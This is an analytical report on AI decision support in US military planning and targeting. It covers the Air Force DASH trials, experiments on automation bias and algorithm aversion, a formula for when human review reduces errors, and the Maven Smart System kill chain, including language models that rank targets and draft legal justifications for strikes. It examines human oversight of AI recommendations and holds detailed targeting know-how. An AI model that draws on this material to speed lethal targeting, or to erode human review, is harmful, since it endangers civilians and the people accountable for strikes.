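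Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind the trials, was more critical. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloudy weather.

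Claude's account is compatible with the claim of human-level accuracy. Software that makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options will also produce 30 times as many bad ones.

The speed figures for DASH 2 are harder to reconcile. Producing a set of plans in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference per plan, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. One operator put the manual process at about ten minutes, not 16. Officials have not explained how they measured each figure, so anyone who quotes a speed-up from DASH 2 should specify which one they mean.

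DASH 3 required more complete plans. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans.

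There are few numbers for MASH so far. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that data analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results. The clearest figure comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, quoted by Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. His team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and with the tool it completed five or six. Some of that improvement may have come from the week of practice, and one captain's estimate cannot show how other teams performed.

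The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate rapid courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley's article of the same title describes runs with and without the companies' tools but gives no performance figures.

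### The best machine against typical people

The DASH 3 comparison is between the best of the competing tools and people in general. The Air Force has not published the success rates of the other tools or of the best human crew. The top result in any group will usually exceed the average, partly through luck, so a fair test would compare best with best or average with average. The results should also include the number of plans, because 291 good plans out of 300 is much stronger evidence than 29 out of 30, though both round to 97%.

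Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in his interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and performance data they knew.

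People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, but the best tools did not. However, programmers at the company with the 97% result had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that the algorithm could use the briefing. The "under a minute" figure excludes the time they spent on this. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat at least some of that work whenever the guidance or the available weapons changed.

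The conditions were still realistic in one important respect, because tired crews in a war would also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. DASH 3 is therefore some evidence that a well-prepared tool can help people who are overloaded and working outside their speciality. It provides little evidence on whether the tool would beat experienced crews at work they do every day.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved cloud, so a 97% success rate in a simulation with little weather may not hold outside it.

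### Who judged the plans

The Air Force evaluated the DASH 3 plans itself. In its accounts, it does not define "viable and tactically valid", give the number of judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Knowing this could change the result, since a judge who expects software to make strange mistakes may look harder for them, and one who hopes the project succeeds may look less hard.

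The squadron that hosts the trials also analyses the results and gives them to Air Force leaders, who use them to develop requirements for future software. The squadron's commander says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the aim is to prove objectively "that the process was better", not to rank the companies. This is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it means that the people who developed the method also judge whether it works.

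A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2, but Air Force officials and participants supplied the performance figures for all the trials. No peer-reviewed or independent analysis appears to have been published. Such an analysis should be possible, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. Publishing the number of plans, the scoring rules and each tool's results would also settle most of the doubts about DASH 3.

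### Were people and software better together?

Testing whether people and AI do better together than either does alone requires results for people alone, software alone and people using software. The published DASH results never give all three on the same measure. DASH 1 comes closest because it gives a decision time for the combined team, but its error figure is for the machine's answers. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared human-only with human-machine performance, but the headline numbers are for the software's output. DASH 3 gives one success rate for the best software and another for people, but none for people who used the software.

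Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the 711th Human Performance Wing, nevertheless told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. She may be right, but a team could also do worse than the tool alone. If a tool produces 100 plans and 97 are sound, an operator who catches the three bad ones improves on the tool, but one who misses them and spoils five good plans by changing them leaves only 92 sound.

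The Air Force relies on people to catch the software's errors, which is a serious concern because only 48% of the crews' own plans for these problems succeeded. Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, especially if the software gives its reasons, so the 48% figure is not an estimate of how well people would check the software's plans. The Air Force needs to measure that separately.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a starting point. If operators had to supply the remaining 20%, any comparison with the 19 minutes people took to write their own plans should include the time they spent on it. The Air Force has not published that time, or the time operators took to choose among the options.

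### Decision support, mostly through interaction

All of these trials tested decision support, since a person chose what to do with the software's recommendations. After DASH 1, Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, rather than an AI commander that orders lethal force. The same article says the software begins some tasks without a prompt. This is still decision support, because the software is starting an analysis, not an attack.

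In many cases a second person would have to decide as well. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for the commander who does. A Space Force colonel on his team said that the department was moving beyond simple decision support, but she was talking about processing information at machine speed, which is still decision support.

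The exchange between operator and software was mostly interaction. In DASH 2, the tool read an incoming order and returned a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons, and the operator picked one. In Nguyen's account of DASH 3, she built on the software's drafts, which is a little closer to collaboration. But the official accounts do not describe the software revising a plan in response to an operator's changes, so they give no evidence of collaboration.

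The extensive mutual adjustment during the trials took place between the operators and the programmers. Programmers asked what codenames meant, operators complained about bad results, and the programmers rewrote the tool. In MASH the programmers sat behind the crew, and Frost reported a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week. A wartime crew would probably not have the programmers in the room, so it might not get the same improvement when the tool misunderstood something.

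### Why faster recommendations move the bottleneck to review

People check some of a plan as they write it, but they start checking a software-written plan only after the software has finished. By Claude's figures for DASH 2, the software's ten plans arrived almost 16 minutes before the crew's three. An operator who then checked all ten would use up the time saved if each check took more than about 95 seconds. Checking only the top three would leave a little over five minutes for each, but the operator would miss a better plan ranked fourth.

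The highest volume in DASH 2 was 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. Nobody could have checked them all in an hour, which allows only 0.6 seconds per solution. The operator would read only the top of the ranked list, so the ranking would remove most of the options, as it can for an army commander.

Ohlund argues for large numbers of courses of action because commanders explore many, carry out a few and keep the others open as the situation changes. This is an advantage if, for example, a tanker aircraft turns back and the software already has a plan that needs less fuel. But someone still has to check that plan before using it, and may have less time to do so by then.

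The speed-ups that include human work are also much smaller than those for the software alone. DASH 1 reported a seven-fold reduction in the combined team's decision time, and Sochia's estimate for MASH amounts to five- or six-fold, while Claude's figures for the software in DASH 2 give 120-fold or more. The tasks differed, so these numbers cannot be compared exactly, but they are consistent with people accounting for most of the remaining time. At five or six taskings an hour, each takes 10 to 12 minutes. If the software needs one of those minutes, making it instantaneous would save at most a tenth of the time.

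The Air Force could shorten the review by giving people fewer faults to find. For example, a simple rule could reject plans that use infrared weapons in heavy cloud before an operator saw them. Claude said that a two-week sprint left no time to build in such checks. But rules only catch faults that someone has anticipated. Hurrying the review is riskier, because people may miss more errors under time pressure, an effect that laboratory experiments have tested. That pressure is greater in a system that recommends targets all day.

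Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, favours keeping the uses of AI narrow. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when uses are narrow, people have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like, so they can notice when something is wrong.

DASH has instead moved towards problems that combine air, sea, space and cyber forces. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He thought this made the software more necessary, because it could suggest a satellite where he would have thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. But his lack of training also makes him less able to judge whether the satellite is a good choice. MASH put Space Force personnel in the crew, which should help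 with satellites, but a small crew will not have a specialist for every kind of system the software can recommend.

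## Experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure

The Air Force relies on its crews to catch the software's bad plans, but the published DASH results do not show how often the crews succeed. Laboratory experiments can measure this because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Researchers can also test for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it also causes errors.

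All the experiments below test decision support. The researchers usually simulated the AI or told participants that some advice came from one, so the results depend more on how people behave than on which AI model was current at the time. However, many participants were civilians doing unfamiliar tasks.

### When checking reduces errors

Suppose a system recommends one of two answers, such as friend or enemy, and a person accepts or rejects it. Three numbers determine how often the final answer is wrong:

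- *a* is the chance that the system is right.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches a wrong recommendation.
- *f* is the chance that the person wrongly rejects a right one.

The final answer is wrong if the system errs and the person misses it, or if the system is right and the person overrules it:

joint error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *af*

The table applies this to two hypothetical reviewers. Each checks 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 90% of the time, so 100 of the recommendations are wrong.

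| Reviewer (invented) | *d* | *f* | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 115 (11.5%) |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 58 (5.8%) |

The weak reviewer makes the results worse than the machine's own 10%. Review helps only if the joint error is smaller than the machine's error:

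(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) + *af* < 1 − *a*

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling 1 − *a* gives

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

In other words, the person must catch more errors than they introduce.

This becomes harder as the system improves. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Even the strong reviewer, who wrongly rejects 2% of the correct recommendations, would add about 20 errors, more than the 10 that could be removed. People also monitor reliable automation poorly, so *d* may fall as *a* rises. This problem contributed to deaths when crews trusted the Patriot air-defence system.

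The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but commanders would not. If every recommendation is to strike a target, the weak reviewer prevents 30 wrongful strikes and blocks 45 valid ones. Anyone who considers a wrongful strike more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target would still want that review.

The formula also doesn't account for good options that the system never presents. This is a risk with AI planners, and War on the Rocks (2026) identifies it in targeting too. Because the formula measures accuracy, it can't be used to determine whether a person ought to approve a strike for legal or moral reasons, or who should answer for the result.

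### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to say whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each. Participants then usually received advice from a supposed teammate, and could keep or change their first answer.

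The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the instructions described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits. However, the differences are small, and few participants had the most background in AI.

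Changing an answer does not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was often right. In practice, the participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to a teammate who had supposedly trained for the task.

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

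The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets started out better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, sex, attitudes to AI, and background in AI. They still cannot say that military training caused the difference, because the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar, and because West Point selects its students.

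Kahn and colleagues also report nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures seem to include every easier trial in which the AI gave correct advice and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer was already correct. They therefore can't be used to estimate *f*, the rate at which people reject good advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the teammate as extensively tested. In this experiment, that description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result does not show well-calibrated trust, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. The same response would show well-calibrated trust in a unit that had sound test results.

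### What serving personnel did

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting than experiments with cadets do, because it tested military personnel on a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike risked high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear.

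One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The researcher also argues that people often claim, without empirical evidence, that automation bias affects targeting.

The experiment seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will accept whatever advice appears on a screen. But soldiers can be reluctant to approve a strike without noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong. Someone who is wary of all the system's advice will reject more bad recommendations and more good ones, so both *d* and *f* rise.

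The researchers also found that explainable AI features, which show why the system made a recommendation, reduced the aversion. This helps if people accept more good recommendations, but is dangerous if the explanations also make bad ones more convincing.

The task in these experiments was very different from the one in the Army War College wargame, where a player defended a failing plan because the machine had approved it, so the results may not conflict. An aircraft's wings and tail are visible on the screen, while the faults in a plan for a Pacific campaign may not be apparent until someone works out the logistics. Rules could also cause overreliance in people who show little bias themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

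Other work with serving officers has studied attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical case to find which ones affect people's opinions. This method can show what makes officers say they trust AI in strategic decisions, but not whether they would catch the AI's mistakes under time pressure.

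### Advice before or after a first answer

Horowitz and Kahn always gave advice after the participant's first answer, but many real systems show a recommendation from the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements using online logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens.

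The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It scored 0.70, with half credit for the inferior medicine. It also gave a short explanation that participants could check. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed countdown clocks, including one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When that time ran out, the clock turned red and counted into negative numbers, but participants could still answer.

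In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the clocks. Those who had worked under time pressure kept their faster habits after the clocks disappeared, so the two conditions affected each other. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 new participants to only one condition. The table shows its main results.

| Clocks | Advice | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Gave the same answer as faulty advice |
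|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No | Before first answer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No | After first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Yes | None | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Yes | Before first answer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Yes | After first answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timing of the advice made no significant difference without clocks. With clocks, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it later and more likely to repeat its errors, but the two groups scored about the same. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that early advice gives the better combination of speed and accuracy under pressure. That may be true where all errors are equally serious, but in targeting, a 59% chance of following faulty advice could matter far more than saving 14 seconds.

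Earlier studies that Swaroop and colleagues cite help explain the pattern. In one, people who started with an AI recommendation moved further away from it when they had more time. In another, people made their own judgment first, and they usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider. Under time pressure, people therefore seem more likely to stick with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

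People who often repeated the AI's errors in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half as well. Participants who relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while those who relied more on it generally did not beat the AI. In a further exploratory analysis, the heavy reliers' accuracy on hard puzzles was 70% when the advice came after they had given a first answer, compared with 55% when it came at the start.

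The participants were American adults recruited online, and giving an imaginary alien the wrong medicine had no real consequences. All the necessary information was on the screen, whereas an air-defence officer has to draw on training and may doubt the sensor data. The effect of timing probably carries over to military decisions better than the percentages do.

### Recommendations and summaries in medical emergencies

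Emergency clinicians are civilians too, but they resemble a military crew more closely because they have expertise, receive information piece by piece and may have to act before it is complete. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians, from trainee surgeons to senior emergency physicians, from six US health systems.

Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real patients. A voice described the case for about 90 seconds, and the clinician had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. Some cases had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the findings as they arrived and highlighted abnormal ones. In a third group, clinicians also received recommendations on transfusion and surgery at the end. The researchers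 simulated the AI and made 25% of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone produced no significant improvement. But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations helps. Neither display slowed decisions.

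In about a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, the clinician had already finished the case before it appeared. Clinicians who did see a recommendation rarely changed their minds. After correct advice, they corrected 15 of 66 initially wrong answers, and after wrong advice, they changed only 2 of 31 initially correct answers to wrong ones.

These results, excluding three unanswered questions, allow a rough check of the joint-error formula. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation gave the right answer in 36 of 70 decisions, so *d* is about 0.51. Those who saw a right recommendation gave a wrong answer in 69 of 201, so *f* is about 0.34. With *a* at 0.75, the formula gives a joint error of about 38%, higher than the simulated system's own 25%.

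The calculation shows that AI advice can improve people's decisions even when their final answers are still worse than the advice. It does not show that hospitals should let an AI system decide, because the researchers chose the system's accuracy and picked cases near the borderline, on which experienced doctors could easily disagree. Most clinicians had also answered before seeing the advice, so *d* and *f* partly reflect their own first judgments.

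### Pointing out what a commander has missed

The aircraft experiments could measure only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. People can also make errors of omission, failing to act because nothing alerted them. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a tool for this problem on 25 students, most of them training as officers or otherwise affiliated with the armed forces.

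Each student played a mission commander protecting a convoy in hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew drones to search for missiles. The commander could halt or reroute the convoy, move drones and request information from a surveillance aircraft. The displays included three 70-inch screens. Twice in each run, the researchers took the commander away to do another task and brought them back to make a decision.

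An eye-tracker followed the commander's gaze. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range, the tool waited three seconds. If the commander had not looked at the relevant part of the screen by then, it showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. It did not recommend a response. The tool followed fixed rules, so the experiment tested automated support more than AI.

Scores depended on the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Each student completed one run with the tool and one without. Scores were higher on average with the tool, but only among students who started without it; those who started with it scored about the same in both runs.

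Jei and colleagues suggest that people benefit more from the tool once they know the task. A simpler explanation is that practice and the tool each raise scores by a similar amount. Students who get the tool second would then benefit from both at once, while those who get it first would lose the tool just as they gain the practice. An experiment with separate groups, which Jei and colleagues recommend, would help decide between these explanations.

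The tool did not significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of them said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool is unobtrusive, but how it helped remains unclear. The sample was small and its average age was 22, so experienced commanders with better scanning habits might gain less.

### What designers and trainers can change

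**When advice appears.** A system can wait for a person's first answer before giving advice if a wrong action would have serious consequences and there is time for a second look. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, waiting added 14 seconds per puzzle. A planning staff would hardly notice that delay, but a ship's crew facing a missile might not have the time. The medical experiment shows that waiting also risks giving advice after people have stopped looking for it.

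**Whether to recommend or inform.** While designing the displays, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed physicians, who wanted clear advice, though some worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it. A junior doctor in the experiment said that defying the AI might feel harder in a real emergency. Junior soldiers could feel the same pressure. A summary leaves more of the judgment to the person than a recommendation does, but it can mislead by emphasising the wrong fact. Summaries also need to be selective. Jei and colleagues cite a study in which people identified the important parts of a military scene better when a tool highlighted only the most relevant items than when it highlighted every person and vehicle.

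One physician found the label "medium risk" confusing because it did not indicate whether to treat the patient. Telling users that a system is well tested also helps little, because they still do not know which recommendations to doubt. A display would be more useful if it marked the cases in which the system's recommendation is uncertain.

For example, the weak reviewer from the table left 115 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system marks 200 recommendations as uncertain, including 80 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 200, they catch 24 errors and wrongly reject 6 correct recommendations. That leaves 82 errors, fewer than the system's 100 without review, and the reviewer has five times as long for each check. But the reviewer would approve the other 800 without checking them, and the method fails if the system is confident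 when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This suggests that training exercises should include faults that trainees don't expect, even if such faults are rare in the real system. West Point's results are encouraging, but a proper test would randomly assign soldiers to different kinds of training and then give them timed decisions with known errors.

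Such a test would have to count good recommendations rejected as well as bad ones caught. Suppose a course in scepticism doubled the weak reviewer's *d* from 0.30 to 0.60 but also doubled *f* from 0.05 to 0.10. In 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer would catch 30 more bad ones but reject 45 more good ones, raising the joint error from 11.5% to 13%.

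## Maven Smart System: target recommendations at high volume

Participants in the laboratory experiments judged one recommendation at a time, with no lives at stake, whereas a military targeting staff may have to judge hundreds in a day. The US armed forces now do much of this work with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven gathers intelligence, marks possible targets, suggests weapons and passes a commander's decision to the unit that will fire. Pentagon officials insist that people make the lethal decisions, which makes Maven decision support. Officials have published far more about Maven's speed than about its reviewers, so it is harder to establish whether those reviewers can check what they approve.

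The programme began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, about four times as many as in March (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Many of Maven's users probably don't work on targeting. The Marine Corps, for example, also files its routine situation reports through the system.

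### From sensor data to a strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally share the work. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven now sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The table combines that account with other descriptions of Maven, including one in SoylentNews (2026), a site that reposts technology news.

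| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fusing sources | Combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Collect intelligence and maintain the databases that feed Maven |
| 2. Detecting objects | Outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue | Look at the image and judge whether the label is right |
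| 3. Nominating targets | Puts detections into a workflow and ranks targets | Choose what to take forward and assess how it serves the operation |
| 4. Proposing weapons | Recommends an aircraft or other weapon and a munition for each target | Compare the options and consider the danger to civilians |
| 5. Approval | Presents the target for approval or rejection | Lawyers advise and a commander decides |
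| 6. Tasking | Sends the decision to the firing unit | The crew launches the weapon |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the middle steps in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. He said that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In Maven, he turned a detection into a target with three mouse clicks. Fewer transfers should mean fewer copying errors. The demonstration shows that nominating a target takes little effort, but not how long an analyst would think before clicking in real use.

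Maven counts as decision support only because a human gives the approval in step 5. The software already does much of the work before that approval and sends the order to the weapon afterwards. If the software also gave the approval, Maven would become decision control, even though the other five steps could run much as they do now. There is no public evidence that the US military has done this.

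Errors can enter at any step, and some are easier to see than others. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026). This figure measures the accuracy of labels at step 2, so it does not mean that 40% of approved targets are wrong. An analyst can often see from a picture that a lorry is not a missile launcher. But if a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers have left, the picture may show exactly the building the analyst expects. A missile can then hit the wrong place even if every later step works as intended.

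The software also misses targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. A reviewer who checks only Maven's list would not find the missed targets.

### Language models and the Agent Network

Language models were added to Maven after image recognition and do different tasks. Operators can ask about the data in plain English, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

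It is unclear which model did what in Iran. Press accounts credit Claude, while Stanley later credited a version of xAI's Grok. Both may have been running in Maven, because the Pentagon was phasing Claude out after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use. Anyone judging the AI's performance would need to know which model handled which task.

The legal drafts deserve more attention than the plain-English search because a lawyer who receives a finished justification starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful. In the experiment with alien patients, people under time pressure followed faulty advice more often when they saw it before forming their own view. It would be safer for the model to list the legally relevant facts, with their dates, and leave the conclusion to the lawyer. The model could also draft the case against the strike.

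Some of the intelligence a reviewer relies on may also be machine-generated. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until November 2025, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. SoylentNews quotes him as saying that no people would take part in producing or distributing those reports. A commander gains little by checking a machine's recommendation against a machine's summary of the same data.

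On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a tool that would automate more of the preparation. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders structured options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and said people would keep authority over targeting decisions. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

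As the Pentagon describes it, the Agent Network is still decision support, but it would change who starts the work. In Stanley's demonstration, a person selected a detection and sent it forward, so people had some control over how fast the queue grew. Agents that scan continuously could fill the queue even when nobody is free to read it. Their work may also be harder to trace. If one agent summarises an old report and another bases an option on that summary, the commander may see a recent option without seeing how old the report is.

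### Where the figures come from

Supporters and critics of Maven repeat the same few numbers, some about what the system could do and others about what the US military did in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

| Figure | What it measures | Capacity or use |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people instead of 2,000 | Staff in an army corps's targeting cell, compared with one in the Iraq war | Capacity, from exercises |
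| 1,000 recommendations an hour | How fast the software could propose targets | Capacity, with no reliable first-hand source |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | Use, but Maven's share is unclear |
| More than 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Targets that officials say they identified and bombed with Maven | Use, on the Pentagon's own account |

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has tested Maven in live-fire exercises since 2020. By 2024, accounts of this work claimed that a cell of about 20 people was as efficient as the cell of roughly 2,000 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. But the larger cell worked in a real war with the computers of two decades earlier, and it probably did some jobs that an exercise leaves out. The comparison also concerns output, so it does not show that the smaller cell made as few mistakes.

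The claimed rate of about 1,000 targets an hour is much harder to trace. SoylentNews attributes it to Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and cites The Register. Whitworth had left that post four months earlier, so at least part of the attribution is wrong. Another account describes more than 1,000 targets an hour as a possible future capability. Reporting on Maven's development gives lower rates of about 1,000 targets a day with image recognition and 5,000 with language models. The higher of these is about 208 an hour, roughly a fifth of the claimed rate.

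The evidence that Maven was used in Iran is stronger. Officials told Bloomberg that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. According to Military Times, the Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. If both figures are right, the coordinates for many of the targets came from another source or were generated earlier.

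Defense Department officials later said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). This statement is the closest thing to official confirmation of Maven's role. "Identify" may cover many things, including retrieving a site that analysts had entered in a database years earlier.

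The campaign had slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies figure reported by Newsmax. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to reporting by The Atlantic relayed in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). These figures all count strikes. No one has published how many recommendations Maven made, how many of them people rejected, or how many of the rejected ones were sound.

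### How long a reviewer could look

Suppose that 20 people did review 1,000 recommendations in an hour. The average time for each review would be

time per review = (3,600 seconds × number of people) ÷ (recommendations per hour × reviewers per recommendation).

With one reviewer per recommendation, that gives 72,000 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds. If two people must review each one, they have 36 seconds apiece. The table applies the same formula to the lower rates, again assuming 20 people.

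| Rate | Per hour | One reviewer each | Two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed maximum | 1,000 | 72 s | 36 s |
| 5,000 a day | 208 | 5 min 46 s | 2 min 53 s |
| First-day strikes in Iran | 42 | 28 min 48 s | 14 min 24 s |

These times are calculated upper limits on the average time available to review each recommendation. The figures of 20 people and 1,000 recommendations come from different claims, and there is no evidence that any staff has reviewed targets at that rate. The calculation also assumes that all 20 do nothing but review. If they worked in three shifts, fewer than seven would be on duty at once, and the 72 seconds would fall to 24. The last row is only for comparison, because the number of reviewers in Iran is unknown and planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. Officers have described very short reviews with Israel's targeting systems in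 Gaza, but no similar testimony about Maven in Iran appears to have emerged.

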